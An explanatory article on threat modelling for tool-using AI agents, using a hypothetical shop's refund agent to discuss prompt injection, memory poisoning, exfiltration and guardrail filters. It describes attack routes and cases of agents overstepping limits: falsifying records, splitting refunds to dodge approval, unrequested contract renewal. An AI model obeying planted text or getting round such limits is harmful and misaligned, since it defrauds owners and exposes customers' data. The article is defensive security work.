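# Threat modelling for tool-using AI agents: what guardrail filters catch and what they leave open

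## What is a tool-using agent, and what is a threat model?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation of it. A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses a tool call (such as a request to search a database or send an email), reads the result and decides what to do next. Definitions of "agent" still vary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but a short one has gained ground among programmers. The developer Simon Willison (2025) gives it in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots that use a language model without letting it direct the work.

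A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect, from whom or what, how harm could occur, what the owner does about each harm, and what risks remain. An agent needs one because it reads text that strangers wrote and acts with its owner's authority, and that text can steer its actions.

A hypothetical online shop runs a support agent that reads a public inbox, looks up orders and addresses, fetches web pages, sends email and issues refunds. The agent can refund up to €200 on its own, but a clerk must approve anything larger. It handles 1,000 tasks a day and reads ten tool outputs (the text a tool returns to the agent) per task, or 10,000 a day. Ten per task is ordinary, since *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on privacy in tool calls, gives a range of 5 to 20 tool calls per request. The shop's staff are the agent's users. Customers are outsiders whose words reach the agent only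 through its tools.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a clerk gives the agent the task "answer the next message in the inbox". The shop's application, which is ordinary code, sends the model the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the inbox tool and fills in its settings. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application runs the tool and adds the result, here a customer's email, to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and chooses the next step, perhaps looking up the order that the customer mentions. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

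This arrangement has one security advantage and one drawback. The shop's own code runs between the model's requests and their execution, so it can compare a refund with the €200 limit and refuse to pay, whatever the model has written. Security engineers call such a place an enforcement point. The drawback is that each request to the model carries the complete prior context, as Anthropic's tutorial on building agents explains, so an email that the agent read in its first step is still part of the model's input in the tenth, when it decides about money.

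### Why the model cannot tell an instruction from data by its position

In a harmless email, a customer tells a shop that the kettle from a recent order arrived with a cracked lid, asks for a refund, and adds, "Please send the confirmation to my work address, I rarely check this one." The email contains information about the kettle and two requests, and the shop wants its agent to grant reasonable requests. But an impostor with someone else's order number could send the same words, and then the confirmation, with any personal details it contains, would go to the impostor.

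Software cuts the standing instructions, the clerk's task and the customer's email into tokens (words or fragments of words) and joins them into one sequence, so the email does not reach the model through a separate channel marked "data". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for a language model, because the model only ever predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

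Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the user, a tool or another source, and train models to rank the user's words above a tool's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect the way the model represents text internally. They placed identical text in different tags and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then put text written by real users in tool tags. The probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool text, so how the text sounded affected their reading more than its tag did.

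The misreading also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues sampled 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes gave the injected request the lowest "user" scores, and 70% of the time when they gave it the highest. The probe results come from four models of modest size, and larger ones may separate roles better. Training clearly helps too, since most of the models tested in another of their experiments almost never obeyed a plain injected command. But the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% when the injected text imitated a source that the model trusts. The labels therefore make attacks less likely to succeed but do not reliably block them.

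### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than its owner or user could have written. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison complains that many people now use it to mean jailbreaking, in which the user themselves persuades the model to break its rules.

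Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the person giving the agent its task tries to get it to break the rules of the model's maker or owner. In a prompt injection, a third party redirects an agent that is working for somebody else. A clerk at the shop who coaxes the agent into writing something its maker forbids is jailbreaking it. A customer who plants a command in an email is attempting an injection, because the email reaches the agent as a tool output.

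Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. The Frontier Model Forum calls a user's own malicious input "direct" prompt injection and malicious input planted by others "indirect", so its definition includes much of jailbreaking. Anyone who reads a figure for "prompt injections blocked" therefore has to find out which kind it counts. The indirect kind matters far more for the shop, because it employs only a few clerks but anyone in the world can write to its inbox.

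### The four questions

Threat modelling is older than language models. Microsoft engineers were writing about threats to their products by 1999, and Adam Shostack, who worked on the practice there, distilled it between 2006 and 2014 into four questions: what is the team working on, what could go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good job? In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a working group of fifteen practitioners that included Shostack, the last question is only whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the softer wording can be useful for beginners, but warns that "good enough" is hard to assess.

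**What are we working on?** For the shop, the answer starts with its assets, which are the things it would not want lost, leaked or altered. These include the money it can refund, its customers' addresses and order histories, and the reputation of its email address. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, assesses security by what happens to assets such as files and credentials. It gives no weight to the model's own statement that an action is safe or approved. This approach also suits the shop, since a courteous conversation may have sent €180 to a thief, while an alarming one does little harm if it moves no money and discloses nothing.

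The answer also has to include the trust boundaries. A trust boundary separates zones with different levels of privilege, and *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, treats every flow of data across one as a potential attack path. All five of the shop's tools cross a boundary somewhere:

| Tool | Who could have written the text it returns | What it can do beyond the agent |
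|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Anyone | Nothing |
| Look up orders and addresses | The shop, but also customers, who type their own names and delivery notes | Nothing |
| Fetch web pages | Whoever controls the page | Reveal to the site's owner whatever the requested web address contains |
| Send email | The shop's mail system | Carry any text to any recipient |
| Issue refunds | The shop's payment system | Move up to €200, or more with approval |

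The second row is easy to get wrong. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools that fetch information into trusted ones, which the system's owner fully controls, and untrusted ones, which outsiders can influence. Outsiders write the delivery notes in an order database, even though the database looks trusted because it belongs to the shop.

**What can go wrong?** Shostack chose this phrasing over questions about "threats" because it prompts more answers and avoids arguments about terminology. It also allows for accidents, which a question about attackers would exclude. The shop numbers its answers to form its threat register.

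**What are we going to do about it?** A control is anything that prevents a threat, makes it less likely, limits its damage or reveals it. The clerk's approval can prevent a large false refund, the €200 limit contains a small one, and a log of payments reveals both. Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Besides adding controls, the shop could eliminate the dangers of web pages by removing the agent's tool for reading them, accept that a few customers will lie about cracked kettles, as they did to human staff, and transfer the risk of fraud by buying insurance.

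**Did we do a good job?** Answering this includes assessing the residual risk, which is the harm that remains possible after the chosen controls are in place. The €200 limit caps each refund but not the number of refunds. If an attacker or a fault caused a €200 refund in each of the day's 1,000 tasks, the shop would lose €200,000 without a clerk seeing any of the requests. The shop could also cap the daily total, and the residual risk would then be the amount of that cap. David C expects that some risk of prompt injection will always remain, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

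### Guardrail filters

The guardrail filter is the control that companies most often sell for agents. It is a classifier or rule that inspects text or a proposed tool call and passes, flags or blocks it. A filter can check the user's request, tool outputs such as emails, web pages and records before the model reads them, and proposed tool calls before the application executes them. Microsoft's guardrails for its Foundry platform cover all three, as well as the final answer to the user.

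Where a filter runs determines what it can catch. In the shop, an input filter checks the clerk's line about answering the next message and will find it harmless every time. The customer's email comes in afterwards, as a tool output. Microsoft's documentation warns that harmful content can pass through tool calls and tool responses unless the owner sets up scanning for them. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says developers can run an input filter either before the agent starts or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel saves time, but the agent may begin work that the filter then rejects. For actions with side effects, the guide recommends a check right next to the tool.

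A filter's detection rate is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Sequeira and colleagues tested their own defence, which checks proposed actions. It blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 4.9%. At the shop's volume, that would mean about 49 interrupted tasks on a day without any attack.

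### Four groups of threats

Four kinds of things can go wrong with the shop's agent. They overlap, since one planted command can also cause a leak, but each needs somewhat different controls.

*Injected instructions* make the agent act against its owner's interests. The attacker may redirect the whole task, change part of it, or add an extra action. In the last case, the agent still answers the email correctly, so the shop may notice nothing. As a blunt estimate of the danger, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. Here, a stranger could send mail in the shop's name and pay out refunds of €200.

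*Data exposure* means that private information reaches someone who should not have it. When an attacker causes this, it is called exfiltration. Willison identifies three capabilities that together make exfiltration possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* points out that a leak can also happen "without an attacker behind it". The agent might answer a question about one parcel by pasting the customer's entire order history, or send the right answer to the wrong person.

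In the third group, *persuasion of humans*, the attack causes harm by influencing a person's judgement. A clerk who approves a €600 refund, for example, probably relies on the agent's summary of the case. People assume that an agent works from genuine information, remembers it correctly and has done what it reports. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how users perceive such attacks, describes ways to subvert each of these assumptions. Filters on proposed actions are of little use here because a false summary involves no tool call to intercept. Sequeira and colleagues exclude misleading summaries from their defence for this reason.

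*Runaway behaviour* is damage that the agent does with no attacker involved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an extreme form of it called a control incident. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and these compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The shop's agent is likely to fail in more ordinary ways, such as misreading the returns policy and offering refunds it should not, or repeating a payment that seemed to fail and paying twice. A catalogue of attacks, such as the draft taxonomy of attacks on agents that NIST (2026) published in November, is the wrong place to look for such cases. A filter that searches for hostile text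 will also miss them, because every email involved may be honest.

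## How do you write a threat model for an agent?

The shop will find its threats more easily if it works in a fixed order. It first lists what it could lose, then who can write text that the agent reads, then how that text can lead to an action, then which actions it cannot undo. It writes down the threats last, each as one sentence in the form "this source, by this route, causes this effect on this asset."

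### What the shop could lose

The shop has listed three assets so far: the money it can refund, its customers' addresses and order histories, and the reputation of its email address. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents under a written policy, gives a longer list that includes the passwords and keys an agent uses to log in elsewhere, the memory it keeps between sessions, the logs of what happened, and the integrity of tool outputs. The shop needs to list that last one too, because if the order database has the wrong record of whether a kettle was returned, later decisions about that kettle will probably be wrong.

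These assets are all inside a computer. Another asset, which is easy to leave out, is the attention of the shop clerk who approves refunds above €200. The approval protects the money only while the clerk has time to read the requests.

### Who can write to the agent

The inbox is the obvious way in, but the full list of authors is longer:

- strangers and customers, who send email;
- customers again, who type names and delivery notes at checkout;
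- the owner of any web page the agent fetches, and anyone who can post a comment or review on it;
- couriers and other companies' mail servers, which send tracking notices and bounced messages;
- clerks and the shop's developers, who write the requests and the standing instructions;
- the agent itself.

The agent belongs on the list because the shop lets it keep notes between tasks, so it doesn't have to work out a courier's claims procedure each time. If the agent copies a paragraph from a web page into its notes, the page's owner is still the author of that paragraph. The agent's old emails raise a similar problem, because a customer who replies to one usually quotes it and can change the quoted text. *Agentao* therefore treats even model-generated plans as untrustworthy, along with tool outputs and other outside content.

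### How a stranger's words become an action

A data flow is usually drawn as a diagram, but a few sentences are enough. A stranger's email enters the model's input when the inbox tool returns it. The model takes an order number from the email and looks up the order, which adds a customer's address to the same input as the stranger's words. The model then proposes a reply, a refund or a web page to fetch. The shop's code carries out the proposal, and money or data leaves the shop.

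This path crosses a trust boundary where the email comes in and another where the money or data goes out. It also crosses a less obvious one in between. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on how agent frameworks authorise actions, places the agent's software and tools inside the trusted zone and the model outside it. The model's output depends on text that an attacker may have written, so the shop's code should treat a proposed refund much like a form filled in by a member of the public.

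The tools may also belong to another company. *ToolMinimize* rates the boundary between agent and tool as "semi-trusted", because the company that runs a tool has its own data policies. If the shop uses an outside mail service, every address in an outgoing email passes through that service's systems.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing each path from untrusted text to a consequential effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. The clerk is that boundary for large refunds, and the €200 limit in the shop's code is the boundary for small ones. The shop has no such boundary for outgoing emails or fetched web addresses, so tracing the paths reveals two gaps before anyone has named an attack.

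It also shows that the agent can change order records, which isn't clear from the list of five tools. The shop thinks of the agent as only looking records up, but when the agent issues a refund, the refund tool updates the order record with the amount, the reason and whether the goods came back.

### What the shop cannot take back

OpenAI defines "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. It is useful to identify this effect for each tool, and ranking the tools by it gives a different order from the one you might expect.

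Reading the inbox or an order changes nothing outside the agent. A refund does, but the shop knows how much it paid and to whom, and can sometimes recover the money. The shop can repair an altered order record if the database keeps the old values, and can easily delete a planted note once somebody notices it. But it can't recall an email, and a single email could contain the records of every customer the agent has looked up in that task. It also can't take back data that the agent has put into a web address it fetched. The shop has set limits only on the refund tool, which looks the most dangerous, and none on the email and web-fetching tools, whose effects it can't reverse.

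An approval step would not close every gap. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by another permitted path. In the shop's case, it could leave through the web tool.

### The register

In the standard form, the first threat is "A stranger, by a command planted in an email, causes the agent to pay a refund the shop does not owe." The shop's register has twelve entries, and the last two columns are the shop's first estimates.

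| No. | Source | Route | Effect on which asset | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | A stranger or customer | A command planted in an email | The agent pays a refund the shop does not owe (money) | Medium | High |
| I2 | The author of a web page | Text that the agent copies into its notes | The agent handles later tasks by the planted text (memory, then money or data) | Low | High |
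| I3 | A customer | A complaint worded to sway the agent's judgement, with no instruction in it | The agent grants a refund that the policy rules out (money) | High | Low |
| D1 | A stranger | A planted command, then the email tool | Customer records reach an outsider (personal data) | Medium | High |
| D2 | A stranger or the author of a web page | A planted command, then a web address with data in it | Customer data reaches the site's owner (personal data) | Medium | High |
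| D3 | The agent, by mistake | A reply with the wrong record or to the wrong person | One customer's data reaches another (personal data) | High | Medium |
| H1 | An attacker, or the agent's own error | The summary attached to a refund request | The clerk approves a large refund on false grounds (money) | Medium | High |
| H2 | An attacker, or the agent's own error | An email from the shop's real address | A customer believes something false and acts on it (customers' money, the shop's reputation) | Low | High |
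| H3 | Too many requests | The approval queue | The clerk approves without reading (the clerk's attention, then money) | High | High |
| R1 | The agent, or a faulty tool | A loop that repeats a tool call | Emails or payments go out again and again (money, reputation) | Medium | Medium |
| R2 | The agent, trying to finish a task | The refund tool's update of the order record | False entries replace true ones (order records) | Medium | Medium |
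| R3 | The agent, trying to finish a task | Permitted actions that get round a restriction | Money leaves without the approval it needed (money) | Medium | Medium |

I3 needs its own entry because it contains no command for a filter to detect. The customer describes a ruined birthday and a crying child, and the agent is more generous than the policy allows. In R2, the refund tool might accept requests only for returned goods, so the agent marks a kettle as returned when the customer still has it. In R3, the agent might reach €600 by issuing three refunds of €200, each within its limit.

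Checking that a register is complete is harder than writing it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a method that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed for its own and other organisations' agents. Each risk has to start from an element of the system, occur through a failure mode and end in a hazard. There are three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, somebody manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. For the shop's refunds, manipulation leads to I1 and agent failure leads to R1. A tool malfunction can also lead to R1, if the payment system reports an error after it has paid and the agent tries again.

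The method's 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards make 540 combinations, far more than anyone could use, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some make no sense. They suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry case studies support. That works for a government writing one register for many agencies, but a single shop that followed the advice strictly might drop the threats specific to its own tools, such as the false "returned" mark, because nobody has published a case about them.

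### Ranking by likelihood and damage

Likelihood means something different for an accident and for an attack. For an accident, it is a rate. If the agent attaches the wrong customer's record once in 10,000 tasks and the shop runs 1,000 tasks a day, D3 will occur about once every ten days.

The same calculation understates the risk from I1. If one email a day contains a planted command and the agent obeys one in fifty, the shop would pay about seven fraudulent refunds a year. Each refund is capped at €200, so the loss would be less than €1,500. But a thief who finds wording that works will use it again, and 200 such emails the next morning could cost €40,000. The register therefore rates the damage from I1 as high despite the cap on each refund.

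The shop also has to decide how much evidence a threat needs before it counts as likely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts evidence about attacks into four levels. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is an observation on a real, unmodified system, level C is a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, and level D is a hypothesis. The levels apply to single steps of an attack. Even if each step has been shown in its own experiment, the chain remains hypothetical until somebody observes all of it together.

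I2 is such a chain because the agent has to read the page, copy the text into its notes, read the notes again during a later task and then do something harmful. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the later steps on OpenClaw, an agent that people operate through messaging apps. They planted a made-up policy in its memory, and in later sessions it refused harmless requests because of that policy. This doesn't show that the agent would also pay a thief. Matsuoka studied a more destructive chain, in which a rule lies dormant in many agents until a message activates it, and found no public case of the complete chain up to early August 2026. I2 therefore stays in the register, rated as unlikely.

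### What the incident record can and cannot settle

Counts of real incidents should settle arguments about likelihood, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks, has tried to use them. In August it released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026). The earlier rankings were based only on practitioners' votes. This time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, its founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company. Classifiers found that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort into categories.

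The vote still counted for three-quarters of the score, and the incidents counted for one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that one noisy year of data should not overrule the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a wide gap between the two should be able to move an entry. Suppose each risk gets one score out of ten from the vote and another from the incident record. A risk with 10 from the vote and 1 from the record gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, while a risk with 3 from the vote and 9 from the record gets 4.5.

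Votes also outweighed incident data in the rankings of prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, and it stayed there, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They put misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top on incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security company Invicti, describes this as the widest gap between the votes and the incident data. Misinformation rose only from ninth place to seventh.

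OWASP explains the low count by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Some evidence supports this explanation, which predicts many demonstrations and few recorded victims. By mid-2025, Willison had listed 17 cases in which data theft by prompt injection worked against commercial products, from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which the data left.

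But the count could also be low because prompt injection is rarer than practitioners fear, or because companies don't report it. A shop that loses €180 to a planted command has little reason to enter the loss in a vulnerability database. Invicti's conclusion that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working" is therefore stronger than the data support. An average over many companies also includes those with mature defences, which a small shop may lack.

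The shop can draw firmer conclusions from the entries on which votes and incidents agree. Two of these are disclosure of sensitive information, in second place, and excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. These entries support ranking D1 to D3 high, along with the threats that depend on the agent's ability to make payments. The record on misinformation is a reason to take H1 more seriously than most practitioners would, because a confident but false summary can lead to a wrong payment without any attacker.

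### Assumptions and exclusions

A reader can judge the register only if the shop states what it took for granted. It makes four assumptions:

- Attackers control text but not code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* assumes the same: its attacker can write an email or a web page, but cannot modify the tools or the policy.
- The agent is "benign but fallible", in the words of *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026). It tries to do its job, but it can make mistakes and outsiders can influence it.
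- The payment system and the order database enforce their own rules correctly.
- The clerks are honest.

The assumption about the agent is the most open to dispute, since a model might conceivably pursue an aim of its own. Khoo and colleagues don't need to settle this, because their category of agent failure covers both misalignment and poor performance. Similarly, R3 in the shop's register describes three refunds of €200, and the shop loses the money whether the agent misunderstood the limit or meant to evade it.

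Exclusions are threats that the shop leaves to somebody else or another document. Deng and colleagues exclude attacks on the model's internal parameters, attacks through hardware, network attacks that make a service unavailable, and "out-of-band social engineering", which means deceiving people through channels outside the agent. The shop can adopt all four, but it has to read the last one narrowly. A fraudster who telephones the clerk is out of scope, but one who deceives the clerk through the agent's summary is still in scope, as H1.

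The shop also excludes from its threat model tools that were malicious or faulty when it installed them. This is reasonable only because its developers wrote all five tools themselves. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of add-ons written by agent users. OpenAI advises recording clear triggers for a new review, which for the shop would include a tool from another company, a new model, a higher refund limit and a second agent.

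### What published aids add and leave out

Several organisations publish lists of threats, which a team writing a register can use to find ones it has forgotten. None was written for this shop, so each list includes entries the shop can ignore and omits some it needs.

**STRIDE**, from Microsoft, is the oldest. It stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). A team considers each kind at each step of its data flow, so it has to look at every component. It would find D1 to D3 under information disclosure and R2 under tampering. It would also ask whether the logs could prove who caused a refund, which the register does not cover.

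STRIDE fits less well where an agent misuses a power it legitimately has. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The agent's permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. No one has spoofed or tampered with anything, or elevated their privileges. I3 and H3 cause the same difficulty, since the customer has only told a sad story and the clerk has only clicked a button that clerks are supposed to click.

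**MITRE ATLAS**, a catalogue by the US non-profit MITRE, records the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Each has an identifier. For example, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* classifies its injected refunds under AML.T0051, prompt injection. The catalogue helps a team think through an attack as a series of steps, and it gives different companies the same names for the attacks they see. Because it describes what adversaries do, it helps little with D3 or R1 to R3 when nobody is attacking.

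**The OWASP list for LLM applications** is broader because it includes misinformation and excessive agency, which can cause harm without an attacker. Its sixth entry, unbounded consumption, covers the costs in R1. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. Some entries matter little to the shop, such as weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to search documents. According to SC Media, OWASP has mapped the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a company that already uses one of them doesn't have to do the mapping itself.

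**The OWASP list for agentic applications**, from December 2025, is for systems in which the model acts as well as answers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the top entry, goal hijack, as malicious content that alters an agent's "objectives or decision path". The phrase "decision path" could cover I3 as well as I1. Other entries cover poisoned memory (I2), the exploitation of people's trust in an agent (H1 and H2) and rogue agents that operate outside their intended scope (R3). Leaked data has no entry of its own, though it ranks second on the other OWASP list. OWASP advises that neither list is complete without the other.

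**The threat model by Deng and colleagues** follows an agent through five stages: starting up, taking in text, reasoning, deciding and acting. This helps show harm that builds up over time, which a list of separate risks tends to hide. In one of their cases, a user asks for a basic security check, and the agent then changes the firewall and restarts services until nobody can reach the system. Each step has a plausible reason and no attacker is involved, so the case resembles R2 and R3. The model is mainly about a powerful agent with access to a whole computer. It doesn't cover a person who approves the agent's actions, so a shop that copied it would have no H entries.

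The aids work best as a check on a finished draft. To choose a control, the shop needs details such as the email, tool and sum of money in I1, which a category such as "prompt injection" leaves out. As an example of such a check, six of the eight attack and failure classes in OpenAI's own table have some counterpart in the register. The other two are compromised suppliers, which the shop has deliberately excluded, and tampering with controls and logs, which it had not considered. It can now either add a thirteenth threat or confirm that the agent has no access to the logs.

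### Two shortcuts

A full register takes time to write, and two well-known rules are meant to give a quicker answer. A fair test of each rule is to change the shop's agent until it satisfies the rule and see which of the twelve threats remain.

Willison's rule is that an agent should lack at least one part of the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If the shop hides all personal data from the agent, D1, D2 and D3 disappear, but a planted command can still trigger a refund, because the agent can pay somebody €200 without knowing anybody's address. If the agent reads only text written by the shop's staff, planted commands disappear, but it can still send the right answer to the wrong customer (D3) or repeat a payment (R1). If the agent can no longer email anyone or fetch pages, it can still issue refunds. The rule is meant to prevent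 data theft, and D1 and D2 are the only two of the twelve threats that disappear whichever part the shop removes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] having access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally. Changing state includes paying money, so the rule applies to I1 as well as to D1 and D2. It also limits I3, because it restricts what the agent may do after reading a stranger's text, whether or not that text contains a command.

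Each remaining threat is still possible in at least one design the rule permits. An agent with [B] and [C] that reads only trusted text can still mix up two customers (D3), get stuck in a loop (R1), falsify a record to finish a task (R2) or split a refund (R3). An agent with [A] and [C] has no private data, but it can still send false statements to the public from the shop's address (H2). Meta acknowledges much of this, listing agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve.

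I2 gets past the rule for a different reason. The rule counts properties within a session and treats a fresh context window (an empty model input) as a new start, but the shop's notes carry text from one session into the next. On Monday, the agent could research couriers on the web with no access to customer data, and on Tuesday it could handle refunds using only its notes and the staff's requests. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, yet a stranger's text saved to the notes on Monday is still there when the agent pays refunds on Tuesday. The shop can fix this by treating the notes as untrustworthy input, but then every session that opens them has property [A].

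The shop's ordinary work needs all three properties at once, because the agent must read a stranger's email, look up an order and then reply or pay. Meta's rule therefore requires human approval or another reliable means of validation. If a clerk had to approve one action in each of the 1,000 daily tasks, an eight-hour day without breaks would allow 29 seconds for each. The shop could reduce the number of approvals if it were willing to treat the address on the order as a trusted recipient and send routine replies there without review. A person would still have to approve every refund, including the €15 ones that the agent now handles alone. The rule would protect the shop from I1 but make H3 more likely, and Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

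## What do guardrail filters detect, and how reliably?

Meta's Rule of Two is a stopgap until detection becomes reliable. The best filters now catch most of the standard test attacks on agents and raise few false alarms. But results vary so much across products and tests that a published score poorly predicts how a filter would do on the shop's own emails and order records.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

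A filter can be a pattern rule, a small trained classifier, or a larger model prompted to make a judgement. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from Meta that supports all three.

A pattern rule is usually a regular expression, a compact description of the strings to match. It can find every sixteen-digit number in an email, or every occurrence of a phrase that attackers often use. It runs almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same text. But it misses an attacker's request that has been reworded, so it is better at detecting text with a fixed form, such as card numbers, than at detecting intentions.

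A small classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, scores a piece of text from 0 to 1. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a line that orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something unsafe scores 1.000. The classifier processes 512 tokens at a time, so the developer has to split a long web page into segments and scan each one. The larger of its two versions takes about 92 milliseconds per segment on a data-centre chip, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily tool outputs fitted in one segment, scanning them would take about 15 minutes of computing a day.

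A filter flags text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

The third kind of filter is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict. Such a judge can compare the tool output with the user's request, or rate the risk of a proposed refund. The comparison helps because "send €180 to this account" may be exactly what the clerk wanted. However, a judge costs more to run than a small classifier, and Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, points out in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that models which generate text are themselves open to jailbreaks and prompt injection. A classifier that only outputs a label can make mistakes, but an attacker can't give it a new task.

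### What the vendors say their filters detect

Meta, Microsoft and Google document their filters in some detail. Meta's toolkit includes AlignmentCheck, which evaluates an agent's reasoning as the agent works. Microsoft sells Prompt Shields for text and a separate "task adherence" check for actions. Google Cloud sells Model Armor.

| Filter | What its maker says it detects | Where it checks |
|---|---|---|
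| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions | User inputs and untrusted content such as web data |
| AlignmentCheck (Meta) | Signs of prompt injection or of a changed goal | The agent's reasoning |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | "User prompt attacks", which are roughly jailbreaks, and "document attacks", which are injections in third-party text | User input for both, and tool responses for document attacks |
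| Task adherence (Microsoft, in preview) | Behaviour that does not fit the user's request or the standing instructions | Planned tool calls and the agent's response |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious web addresses, and several kinds of abusive or dangerous content | Prompts and responses |

The definitions behind these entries differ more than the names suggest. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only text that explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. The first version had an extra label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, which is close to the usual meaning of prompt injection. Meta dropped that label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". If an impostor sends the shop a polite email asking for the kettle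 refund's confirmation to go to a new address, the email is benign by Meta's definition because it doesn't try to override any instructions.

Microsoft sorts document attacks mainly by what the attacker wants. Its categories include commands to falsify information, steal or delete data, defraud the user, spread malware and make the model unusable. A command to pay a stranger would count as fraud, whatever its wording. Microsoft also lists four methods, such as role play and encoded text, that appear in its list of user attacks too.

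Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* is the most open of the three about limits. Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately, with no memory of the conversation, and does not decode encoded text. It scans only the first 256 web addresses it finds. Customers choose a confidence level as the threshold for each category. Google Cloud suggests starting injection detection at the medium level and warns that the most sensitive setting can produce many false positives.

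Neither Microsoft's page nor Google Cloud's gives a detection rate. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in a private set of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the first version. The same classifier does less well on injections in tool outputs, which are the shop's main concern.

### Testing filters on what an agent reads

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used three public benchmarks to test fifteen detectors and two model judges on the kind of text they would process inside an agent.

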